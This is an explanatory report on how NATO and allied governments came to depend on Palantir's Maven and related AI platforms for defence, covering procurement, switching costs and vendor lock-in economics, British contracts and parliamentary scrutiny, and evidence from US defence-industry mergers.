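# Allied governments' dependence on a single private AI supplier for defence

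## What allied armed forces buy from AI companies

Most military artificial intelligence is software for handling information. Armed forces collect more images, reports and sensor readings than their staffs can review, and over the past decade they have bought programs that sort this material, identify objects in it and help officers plan. Many US allies buy these programs from the same few American companies. One is Palantir Technologies, which sells the Maven Smart System that NATO's military headquarters adopted in 2025. Another is Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose Claude AI models.

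The worry about these purchases is single-supplier dependence, which means that a military function would stop or degrade badly if one company's product disappeared. An army that buys from one company but could return to its old tools within a day is not dependent on it. Officers and ministers disagree about whether the best available system is worth the dependence, and the two sides are often thinking of different parts of the technology.

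### From a satellite to a commander's screen

A military AI system has six layers, and a single picture can pass through all of them: sensors and the data they produce, the servers that hold the data, a data platform, AI models, applications, and the person who decides.

Suppose a commercial satellite photographs a port and an allied government gives the photograph to NATO. The file first goes to a server, which may be in a military data centre or in a commercial cloud, where a company such as Amazon rents out computers over a network. It then enters a data platform such as Maven, software that combines data from many sources into one picture and lets users build applications on it. The platform ties the photograph to an ontology, a map of what each piece of data represents (a unit, a ship, a target) and how the pieces relate. This links the photograph to other data about the same port, such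 as last week's intelligence report.

Armed forces use AI models to analyse data. An image-recognition model can mark the ships along a quay, and a large language model, which is trained on text and answers in ordinary sentences, can summarise reports about those ships for a staff officer. Applications present this information in a form suited to a particular job, such as a map for the officer on watch or a list for the people who select targets, and the commander sees the application and makes the decision.

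Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) describes the work that such a platform replaces. Staff officers spent hours or days searching separate databases, many of them incompatible, to check a friendly unit's supplies against nearby enemy activity.

A government that shares an image with NATO can restrict its use, but in the past the restriction worked only as long as everyone remembered it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI in the NATO team that runs Maven, described a newer method in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a nation marks a commercial image "not for targeting", his team can add a metadata tag that keeps the image out of all targeting workflows. The watch officer might still see the port on a map, but the targeting staff would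 never see that photograph. Cryptography binds the restriction to the data, so it stays with the image as it moves between NATO systems.

Two separate programs share the name Maven. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 because of protests by its employees. That image-recognition program still exists, under the American National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Maven Smart System, spun off in 2021, mainly joins databases. A headquarters that buys it therefore buys a platform, and other companies may supply the models that run on it.

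### A supplier inside a supplier

A ministry that buys from one supplier may therefore also depend on other companies whose models run in that supplier's product, and it can miss this even if it reads its own contract closely. NATO's contract is with Palantir, but its version of Maven supports models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, as Rozouvan reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an automated news summary, adds the French firm Safran.AI, whose algorithms analyse satellite images. If the port's ships appear on the map because a Safran model found them, a fault in that model affects what the commander sees in Palantir's product.

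The inner layer, the AI model, is easier to change than the platform around it. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the platform supports any AI model. A headquarters that replaces its language model has to retest its ontology, access rules and applications, but one that replaces the platform has to rebuild them. When the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems, the dispute was over the model layer.

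### Three different complaints

Critics of these contracts tend to conflate reliance on one supplier, as defined above, with reliance on foreign infrastructure and loss of control over data. A state relies on foreign infrastructure when someone abroad owns, or can switch off, the servers and networks on which its software runs. It has control over its data, or data sovereignty, when it can decide who may read the data, copy it or compel its disclosure.

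An army can have any one of these problems without the others. A platform built at home but run on an American cloud has only the infrastructure problem. Germany's objection to Palantir is chiefly about data. Thomas Daum, who heads the country's military cyber defence, called it "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the national database, as Desmarais reported in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*. Hosting the data on German servers would not meet that objection. Taken literally, the objection also applies to a European supplier whose engineers needed the same access, although the German armed forces are considering European firms.

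NATO's officers answer the criticism by claiming full sovereignty. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the alliance's Maven team, told AFCEA that NATO owns all its data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every software update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir said the alliance owns the software too. These claims come from the programme's director and its supplier, and according to the ThreatCluster summary, Maven runs on Amazon's cloud. But David is much better placed to know about NATO's classified installation, and the summary may describe a different one, since it concerns a demonstration for vendors.

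Even if all of this is right, it settles only the complaints about infrastructure and data. Owning an installed copy of a program does not guarantee the ability to repair and improve it once its maker has gone. NATO has some people who could try, because the system's developers include data engineers, programmers and analysts from two NATO bodies as well as Palantir's engineers (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). But owning the servers does not determine how far NATO's staff could get without Palantir. The complaints also overlap, because a nation's control over its data depends partly on Palantir's code, which enforces the tag that keeps a photograph out of targeting.

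### How NATO bought Maven

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which acquires technology for the alliance, bought Maven for Allied Command Operations. That command runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters at Mons in Belgium. The agency finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 and announced it on 14 April. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the process took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that "insane by defence standards", because military software usually takes years to arrive and is out of date when it does.

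NATO allies agreed to buy Palantir's Maven through a sole-source contract, meaning one awarded without competing bids, a SHAPE representative told Rozouvan in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. The representative justified the decision by saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". Another NATO official said that Maven would appear at the alliance's 2025 interoperability exercise but that, for technical reasons, NATO would not officially test it there alongside other systems.

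The contract's value is not public, and Breaking Defense noted at the time that NATO had not disclosed it. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for a Maven prototype, and the ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion through 2029, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Those sums cover a different and much larger set of users, so they are little help in estimating what NATO pays.

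Staff quickly began using Maven, first in an exercise in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people attended a training course at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs NATO's largest exercises. David described the exercise that followed, Steadfast Duel, as the first real test for Allied Command Operations. In January 2026, the Italy-based corps then leading NATO's reaction force completed its own Maven course, according to NRDC-ITA (2026).

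The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. It also received full security accreditation for NATO's classified network, which allows headquarters to use it on real missions as well as in exercises. The software had met the command's requirements, but the Joint Warfare Centre describes the milestone slightly more narrowly, as full *technical* operational capability, and treats the rollout to all subordinate headquarters as still to come.

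SHAPE heads nine operational commands, according to NATO. By March 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System was running at SHAPE and at the joint force command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and the command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to get it that April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, gave these details to Rozouvan in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Morley said, and he urged care over how data goes in and comes out.

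His remark bears on how dependent NATO is, because a headquarters that is still learning what a system can do could probably manage without it, but this becomes less likely as staff build on it. David wrote in June 2026 that more than 50 applications had gone into service during 2025, although a few weeks earlier he had told a conference in Brussels that the number was under 50. Palantir's engineers supply the software and soldiers build the applications. He expected hundreds of soldiers to be building them by the end of the year. His team of eight had connected 15 existing systems to the platform, which had more than 10,000 users.

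Alongside Maven, NATO is installing SitaWare Headquarters, command software from the company Systematic, for its land forces under a 2024 contract, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Marks Milestones in Land Command and Control Modernization* (2025). Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a German officer who rates Maven's military value as enormous, has pointed out that member states can pick other software as long as it connects to NATO's, according to Particle.news' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir's Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*.

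### Who else depends on Palantir

Palantir does not disclose who its European clients are or what they buy. In October 2026, journalists from eighteen countries, led by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, published the fullest count so far, based on a survey of governments, public records and some freedom-of-information requests. They found contracts worth at least €1.4 billion with national governments in at least eleven European countries (VSquare, *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on 'Dangerous' Palantir*, 2026). Armed forces use the software in eight of those countries and national police in five.

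The European total is a minimum and includes spending outside defence. *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) lists health care and customs among the uses. Much of the money probably comes from Britain. *'A new kind of power'* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) puts Palantir's British public contracts, including its work for the National Health Service, at nearly £1 billion. That is about €1.15 billion, or roughly four-fifths of the European total if the two tallies cover the same contracts. Other counts use different definitions. *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* (The Wald Brief) counts nineteen European countries that use Palantir software, including France.

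| Country | Known use of Palantir | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence, health and police; its most important customer outside the United States | Considering British alternatives for the health contract | Brommersma and Cadwalladr |
| Netherlands | Defence, since 2010, on a "very limited" scale | Wants a full alternative within two years | Desmarais |
| Denmark | Seven-year deal for Maven and another Palantir platform, Foundry | Looking for local replacements | Desmarais |
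| Germany | Police in three states | Armed forces refuse to contract with Palantir | Desmarais |
| Spain | One national contract, worth €16.5 million, from 2023 | Declining to renew it | Desmarais; Brommersma and Cadwalladr |
| Switzerland | The military has repeatedly rejected it on security grounds | No change | Brommersma and Cadwalladr |

Poland has signed a contract for Maven, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* on 30 November. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a follow-on agreement for Palantir software, worth £240.6 million, in December 2025. Its *UK5* (2025) notice describes the software as interoperable with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies, so one ally's purchase can give others a reason to buy from the same company.

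European users depend on Palantir but account for a small share of its revenue, which limits their power to press for better terms. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders in August that growth in Europe "sucks". The company expects more than $8 billion in revenue in 2026 alone, while the €1.4 billion covers contracts that run over several years.

Follow the Money's survey covered Europe and Israel, whose army works closely with Palantir. It provides no basis for a figure on Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia, all close American allies, and the European pattern may not hold in Asia and the Pacific. Weisenberger (2026) complains in *The global reckoning over Palantir and Cellebrite* that Australia has held no inquiry into Palantir and has not explained the risks.

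### The case for one common system

NATO's officers defend Maven first as a remedy for poor interoperability. For decades, the allies have had incompatible radios and fuel nozzles that do not fit a neighbour's fuel tanks. Lubecke argues that armies had tanks and aircraft in the First World War but could combine them properly only in the Second, when radio let their crews communicate. Russia's war in Ukraine seems to him to resemble the earlier stage. Soldiers in hostile countries now have more combat experience than most of NATO's, but he thinks the alliance can make up the gap with the "power of 32", which means moving all the allies' data to wherever someone needs it.

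The second part of the case is speed. The allies could in principle get a common picture by agreeing on common standards and letting each army choose its own software, and NATO has tried this. Lubecke says the effort grew out of problems in Afghanistan and has made slow, hard progress for a decade, whereas his team reaches milestones in days or weeks. Poland and other European supporters of Palantir add that Europe's own products lag years behind and that the Russian threat leaves no time to wait for them. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports a harsher version from Karp, who told European journalists on 27 November 2026 that the people in charge of the continent's innovation policy either lacked competence or would not take difficult decisions. Karp has an obvious interest in saying so, but the officers who make the milder argument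 use the software, and their evidence on speed is good. NATO had a working, accredited system about fifteen months after signing.

Their evidence that Maven is the best system is thinner. "Proven" here means that nine nations were using it and that American forces have relied on it in combat, including, according to press reports, for strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. This shows that the software can handle heavy use, but NATO never found out how a rival would have done because it made a sole-source purchase. For its air command system, NATO is comparing suppliers. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* announced contracts with Anduril, Palantir and Athea after a competition. Each company will install its product in NATO's own environments for trials against realistic missions, and then NATO will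 choose one of them.

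## How a supplier becomes hard to leave

NATO bought Maven in six months but would probably need longer to leave it. Staff keep adding to a data platform as they use it, and some of what they add does not work on any other platform. A customer's switching cost is everything it must spend or lose to move to another supplier. A customer is locked in when that cost keeps it with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting again.

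### From the first database to accreditation

The process begins when engineers prepare ordinary data for the supplier's platform. An army's maintenance database might identify a lorry by serial number and record its condition as "3". Before a planner can find out how many lorries a brigade could move tomorrow, engineers have to connect the database to the platform, correct its errors and map it to the ontology. The platform can then treat the serial number as a lorry, the "3" as "under repair" and the lorry as part of a particular unit. Engineers have to repeat this work for every new data source.

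A departing customer can take much of this with it. In its British government catalogue entry for Gotham, its platform for planning missions and running investigations, Palantir promises to export all data in non-proprietary formats. Louis Mosley, who leads the company in Britain and Europe, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that customers also own the code they write to transform their data, and that this code is in open-source languages such as Python (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The company's standard terms, which the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom-of-information law as *Palantir Terms of Service* (2026), support his claim about ownership.

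Applications are harder to move. An application consists of logic, such as a rule that nobody may assign a lorry under repair to a convoy, and tooling, which includes the planner's screen, the permissions, and the function that writes the planner's decision back into the data. The customer can export the logic but has to rebuild the tooling on the new platform. It may not own all the logic, because the Australian terms give Palantir ownership of any improvement to its technology, and one of the two released versions extends this to models and plug-ins developed under the agreement. A customer whose own soldiers build the applications, as NATO's increasingly do, therefore probably keeps more when it leaves than a customer that relies on Palantir's engineers.

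A customer that changes supplier loses the benefit of most of its training, system connections and security accreditation. Officers who know one product have to learn another. When the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Mosley about the links between the platform and a customer's older systems, he agreed that the customer would need to replace them. Security accreditation covers only one system, so a replacement needs its own.

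The Australian terms also limit how a customer can prepare to leave. The customer may not use the platform to design anything that performs similar functions. Its right to use the software stops when the contract expires, so a replacement has to be working by then. It can ask for 30 more days of access, but only to retrieve its data, and it must return or destroy the documentation. Britain and NATO may have negotiated better terms.

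Keeping an old copy is a poor alternative, because Palantir updates its platform about once a month and does not support versions that a customer has blocked from updating.

Mosley told the MPs that the risk of the NHS becoming locked in was, technically, "extremely low". His example was a Cabinet Office programme that used Palantir's Foundry platform from about 2020 to track goods crossing the border after Brexit. When the contract ended, he said, officials exported the data and logic to another system, as far as he knew "seamlessly". Martin Wrigley, an MP who has designed such systems for 40 years, had heard that the border system ended up unused and that Palantir had resisted its closure. Even on Mosley's account, leaving was easy because the border problem had become less urgent, whereas an army would have to change platforms during operations.

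### The hold-up problem

Oliver Williamson described this kind of trap in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), calling it the "fundamental transformation". Many firms may compete for a contract at the start, but once one has won it and the two sides have invested in working together, outsiders can no longer compete on equal terms.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained the danger in 1978 using the example of a printing press. A printer installs a press to serve one publisher. If the press would earn much less with any other customer, the publisher can demand a lower price after installation, and the printer will accept anything better than the next-best offer. The amount at risk is the difference between what the press earns now and what it would earn elsewhere. In a hold-up problem like this, one side can demand better terms because the other has made an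 investment it cannot recover elsewhere. With a data platform, the customer has made most of the investment, so the supplier can demand more.

The two main protections these economists saw were owning the asset and signing a long contract before investing. A ministry is unlikely to buy Palantir, but it could fix the renewal price before its staff build anything.

From the 1980s onwards, Paul Klemperer studied how switching costs affect suppliers' behaviour. Firms that expect to lock customers in will compete hard to win them, charging low prices at first and higher ones later. Palantir's first NHS contract, during the Covid pandemic, cost £1. Mosley said the company had offered its help free in an emergency and charged the £1 only because of a procurement rule, but he also compared such trials to a cheap introductory magazine subscription. Onwurah objected that small firms cannot afford to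 give their services away.

Lock-in does not always leave the customer worse off over the whole relationship, because a low price at the start can make up for a high price later. But this depends on real competition for the first contract.

The most that a supplier can charge follows from the customer's alternative. Let R be a rival's yearly price, Q the extra yearly value of the incumbent's better product, S the one-off switching cost and T the length of the contract in years. Leaving out interest, the customer does better to stay as long as the incumbent's yearly price is no higher than

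R + Q + S/T

Suppose that a rival would charge £30m a year, that the incumbent's product is worth £10m a year more to the ministry, and that switching would cost £90m. Spread over a three-year contract, the switching cost is £30m a year, so the incumbent could charge up to £70m a year before the ministry would be better off leaving. A ministry with no existing supplier would pay up to £40m a year for the same product, so only the remaining £30m comes from lock-in. People who think the best system is worth the dependence are usually talking about the product's extra value, while their opponents are usually talking about the switching cost.

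This is an upper limit, and the actual price may be lower. A rival that wants the business may offer to pay part of the cost of switching. The supplier may also charge less than it could to protect its reputation with other governments, or because it particularly wants to keep the ministry as a customer.

The premium the incumbent can charge also depends on how many years the ministry spreads the cost of moving over. If the incumbent charges the full £30m a year through three successive contracts, the ministry pays £270m to avoid a single move costing £90m. If the ministry spread the cost of the move over those nine years, it would come to £10m a year, and the ceiling would fall to £50m. But this works only if the new system is easier to leave than the old one, which modular design is meant to ensure. Otherwise, the new supplier could charge the same premium at the next renewal.

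Switching costs also grow with use. Each good application makes the platform more valuable and adds to what the customer would have to rebuild. If the switching cost S rises from £90m to £150m, the ceiling on the supplier's price rises from £70m to £90m a year, even though the rival's offer hasn't changed.

### Why no ally wants to leave first

An ally that leaves a shared platform alone loses something more, because it can no longer exchange data so easily with those that stay. Call this loss A, again per year. The ceiling for a lone leaver becomes

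R + Q + S/T + A

If all the allies move to the same new system, or to systems that work together, A falls to zero. Suppose ten identical allies each face the numbers above, with A at £20m, and the supplier charges £75m a year. The table shows one ally's yearly cost, including lost quality and lost sharing.

| One ally's choice | The other nine stay | The other nine leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | £75m | £95m |
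| Leave | £90m | £70m |

All ten allies would save £5m a year by leaving together, but an ally that left alone would lose £15m a year, so each one stays while it expects the others to stay. The supplier can therefore charge more than any of them would pay if they could leave as a group.

The same figures favour leaving once enough allies have gone. If the loss depends on how many partners use the other system, an ally gains by leaving once four of the other nine have left, but does better to stay if only three have. The last to leave would be worst off, paying £95m.

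In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that identical firms which know one another's preferences will not get stuck with an inferior standard, because the first to switch can be confident that the rest will follow. Firms may get stuck if they are unsure of one another's preferences or want different things. Both conditions hold among the allies. Denmark is looking for local replacements while Poland has just signed for Maven, and neither can be sure what the other will do in five years. Collective bargaining is one way to reduce that doubt, but it would not help much if each ally then bought its own incompatible national system, because A would remain.

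### Britain's two defence contracts

Britain is the best-documented case. The defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in a written answer, *Palantir* (2026), that British forces were using Palantir's software before the Ministry of Defence signed its first formal enterprise agreement with the company in November 2022. The agreement was worth £75.2m and ran for three years from December 2022, according to the ministry's award notice (Ministry of Defence, 2023). It covered Palantir's software at all security classifications. The ministry did not advertise the contract, so there was no competition even at the stage when rivals would have been on the most equal terms.

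The second agreement, worth £240.6m, also runs for three years. The ministry signed it on 30 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 April 2026, four months after the first ended. The average yearly price rose from about £25m to £80m.

The second award was also sole-source, which British law calls a direct award. UK Defence Journal quoted Pollard giving two legal grounds for it. The first allows a direct award if, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and there is no reasonable alternative. The second allows a direct award to an existing supplier if switching would bring in incompatible products and cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". On 4 March, Pollard (2026), in *Ministry of Defence*, mentioned only the second ground and said the armed forces needed continuity. That ground makes the difficulty of switching a legal reason not to hold a competition, so lock-in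 from one contract can help the supplier win the next.

The Ministry of Defence's own reasons closely match the formula. In its *Transparency Notice* (2025), officials wrote that changing supplier would mean rebuilding and reaccrediting the data architecture, retraining staff and disrupting current operations, all of which belong to S. They also cited harm to interoperability with NATO and allied partners, which belongs to A. The officials had a motive to overstate these difficulties, because the law required them to be disproportionate. But they were also publicly telling their supplier that they could not easily leave, which a buyer would not normally want to exaggerate.

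None of this proves that Palantir raised its price for the same service, because the ministry may be buying more. The 2022 agreement allowed any part of defence to use the software, and use may have spread widely in three years. A partnership signed in September 2025 added plans to develop AI tools for planning and targeting. In *Sovereignty for sale*, Freedman (2026) suggested that the greater emphasis on digital warfare in Britain's latest defence review could also justify a higher price. If the ministry could have had an equal substitute for the old price of £75m, its decision to pay £165m more would mean that it valued avoiding a move to another supplier at £165m or more.

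The government's statements to Parliament about scope do not settle the matter. Pollard told the Commons on 10 February that the agreement "covers existing services", according to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the official record of the debate. He also listed new commitments from Palantir, including £1.5 billion of investment in Britain, a mentoring scheme for small defence firms and a European defence headquarters in London. These may benefit the country, but they are not software for the armed forces and do not explain what the ministry gets for its £240.6m. In another answer, Pollard (2026) said the ministry does not routinely publish lists of projects that use particular software. Without such a list, outsiders cannot work out a price per user or per project.

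British law may also limit how far Palantir can exploit its position. The Ministry of Defence's contract notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), classes the agreement as a "qualifying defence contract". The price of such a contract normally consists of the supplier's allowable costs plus a regulated rate of profit, which could keep the price well below the formula's ceiling. Since 2024 the rules have allowed other pricing methods in some cases, and the notice does not show which method the ministry used.

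The case for lock-in therefore rests more on the ministry's stated reasons than on its bill. David Allen Green, a former government lawyer who worked on procurement, examined both awards in *Land and Expand*, a post on his blog emptycity. He points out that the 2022 contract has a schedule headed "Exit Management Plan", which the government has not published. He argued that, whatever the plan contains, it was not good enough to allow a competition three years later. He also points out that Palantir's 2022 press release presented the software as part of a plan reaching to 2030, although the contract would end in 2025. The ministry was making a long investment under a short contract, the exposure that Williamson and the others warned about. Green does not blame Palantir, which in his view acted lawfully and as any rational company would.

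In the February debate, MPs twice asked Pollard for the exit strategy. He said the ministry took lock-in "very seriously", but his answer was mostly about data, which stays in Britain under the ministry's control. He also said that he wanted more companies to provide AI services and that the ministry kept all its contracts under review, but he did not describe an exit plan. The performance measures in the contract notice cover availability, support, programme requirements and social value, but not readiness to leave.

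The next day, a minister told the House of Lords that the 2022 agreement had enabled Palantir "to embed itself in all sorts of operations", according to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, replied that Britain was handing a contractor the skill of using its defence data, a skill he thought the state should keep. The minister gave the same assurances about control of the data. These do not answer Fox's objection, because an army can own all its data and still lack people who can make it useful without Palantir.

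### The Commons committee's report

On 3 June 2026 the committee that had questioned Mosley published its report on digital government, which mainly concerned civilian services. The committee cited a proposal to reserve a growing share of "non-defence" AI spending for British firms, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report on making the UK* (2026). It mentioned Palantir's role in defence but did not study the defence contracts in detail.

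MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir the most worrying case of the public sector's reliance on a few large technology companies, and its growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). They urged the government to use a break clause in 2027 to end Palantir's seven-year, £330m contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which joins up hospital data, and to have the NHS build a replacement or buy one from a British provider. They also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The recommendations do not bind the government, whose reply was due on 20 July, according to the committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

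Palantir says, as Mosley told the MPs a year earlier, that customers own their data and logic and can move both to another platform. Its catalogue entry goes further, claiming that the company designed its software "to prevent vendor lock-in". The claim about data is credible because the contract terms support it and the export formats are common. But moving data is only part of switching suppliers, and the ministry's notice is mostly about what an export does not carry over.

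On 29 June, a minister told the Lords that officials had told him Palantir was "the only available platform" that could do what the defence ministry needed, according to Hansard's *Palantir* (2026). The committee had reached nearly the opposite view, writing that Palantir was "far from the only company" able to provide the data-analysis software that public bodies need, as quoted in *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* (Clark, 2026). Baroness Goldie, a Conservative, had told the Lords in February that she understood British companies were interested in bidding for the defence contract.

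Both claims could be true. Several companies may be able to build a data platform for a ministry starting from nothing, while none could have replaced a working, accredited system across the British forces by April 2026. The ministry held no competition in 2022 or 2025, so nobody knows how close a rival would have come.

The minister also told the Lords that the government was looking at smaller firms and others that could provide the same capability, so that it could hold a competition next time. The present agreement ends on 31 March 2029. For a rival to take over that day, its system would already have to be connected and accredited, with trained staff, and the ministry would have to pay for much of that work while still paying Palantir.

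## What mergers among arms makers did to prices and supply

The formula for a locked-in customer gives only the highest price a supplier could charge. The arms industry offers some evidence on how close suppliers come to charging it. In the 1990s, American weapons makers merged until the Pentagon had only two or three possible suppliers for many of its most expensive purchases. Economists have since compared Pentagon contracts from before and after the mergers.

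### From 51 companies to 5

In 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 arms-industry executives to dinner. The Cold War was over and the defence budget was falling. Perry showed a graph suggesting that the Pentagon could no longer support all their companies. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the industry to consolidate. The Pentagon would pay part of the restructuring costs, but he would not choose which companies merged. Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta, a guest, named the evening the "Last Supper", as Mullins recounts in *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025).

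Prime contractors sell directly to the government and manage the smaller suppliers. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, calculated that the five largest contractors received 21.7% of Pentagon contract spending in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000. More than two-thirds still went to other companies, so "51 to 5" makes the market sound more concentrated than it was. But a company that makes boots cannot supply missiles, so the Pentagon's counts of suppliers for particular classes of weapon better show the choice it had.

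| Weapon class | US contractors, 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Missile and aircraft makers had finished merging by 1998, but shipbuilding lost three more companies after that. The launch-vehicle count covers only expendable rockets, so it leaves out SpaceX, whose partly reusable rockets were carrying American military satellites by 2020. SpaceX was an outsider with civilian customers, and it had entered one of the most concentrated of these markets.

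Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, thinks the dinner gets too much of the blame. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, well before Perry spoke. She also cites research finding that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. The Department of Defense gives more weight to budgets. Mergers and acquisitions averaged $10–11 billion a year when defence spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year when it grew after 2001. On either account, the industry would probably have shrunk without Perry's encouragement, though he may have sped up the process and helped some mergers win approval from the competition authorities.

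### What the mergers did to contracts

Carril and Duggan studied the effect of mergers using the four largest defence mergers of the 1990s: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments. They sorted 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets and looked at how much each merger should have changed concentration in each market. Comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would not isolate the effect of mergers, because a company that invents a much better missile will gain market share and win contracts without competition even if nobody has merged.

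They measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and a figure near 0 for a market of many small firms. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.6% of the guided-missile market and Martin Marietta had 4.9%, so the merger should have raised the market concentration index by about 0.02. In the market for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.7% but Lockheed had almost nothing, so the index should have barely changed. If mergers affect how the Pentagon buys, its missile contracts should have changed more than its gun contracts.

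A merger between two firms with 10% of a market each, which raises the index of market concentration by 0.02, added about 7 percentage points to the share of Pentagon spending awarded without competition or after a single bid. That share had averaged 42%. The merger also moved about 5% of spending from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Cost-plus contracts had averaged only 15% of spending. As a check, the economists looked at the markets that would have been affected by the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the Justice Department blocked in 1998. Awards without competition did not rise there, which makes it more likely that the completed mergers caused the change elsewhere.

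Despite this, Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the Pentagon paid more. Total spending fell relative to other markets in those that the mergers had concentrated, and officials modified fewer contracts in those markets after signing them. The contract data do not include quantities, so lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought less. The economists therefore examined 194 major weapons programmes, 118 of them run by companies that merged. After a merger, a programme's total cost rose by 1% to 2% compared with programmes run by other companies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

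The study is good evidence against a very large price increase but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. The usual margin of error around its estimate runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%, and a 13% rise on a fighter programme would be a great deal of money. If mergers also let the remaining competitors raise their prices, comparing the two groups would miss that effect.

Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is the Pentagon's power as a buyer, which they infer from the absence of higher costs and did not test directly. Sales to the US government made up about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, and a company that overcharges on one programme may lose the next. Mergers may also have made the companies more efficient, which would hide some increase in their profit margins.

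### Why officials still call the mergers harmful

According to the White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022), the department's findings showed that "extreme consolidation" endangered national and economic security. The department warned of higher costs to taxpayers but acknowledged that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and programme prices. Its arguments about supply and innovation are stronger.

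These claims are compatible with Carril and Duggan's findings. The army may pay a fair price for tracked combat vehicles and still have no other supplier if the only company making them has a fire or a strike. A study of prices also could not detect a better weapon that nobody offered because the firm that might have designed it had closed. Carril and Duggan could not observe the quality of what the Pentagon bought, and their data end in 2001, when many of the weapons in service had been designed before the mergers.

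The official account may still overstate the role of mergers. Mullins attributes the industry's lack of spare capacity mainly to governments that closed their own arsenals, companies that stopped keeping stocks of parts, and contracts that never paid for idle production lines. Between 1990 and 2001, government-owned ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13, and contractors' facilities from 163 to 69. Even with more competitors, companies bidding under the same contracts would have had good reason to cut idle capacity.

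Blocking mergers may not secure supply. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* says that the Pentagon is the market's only customer and that a new submarine builder would need a shipyard costing billions of dollars. Heritage's analysts worry that officials will pursue competition for its own sake when the military's real need is uninterrupted supply.

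### The F-35: many allies, one manufacturer

If the Pentagon's buying power kept American prices down, allies cannot count on the same protection, because each buys far less. The F-35 fighter is the closest precedent for an alliance that relies on one company. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, Pratt & Whitney makes its engine, and nineteen governments have agreed to buy it.

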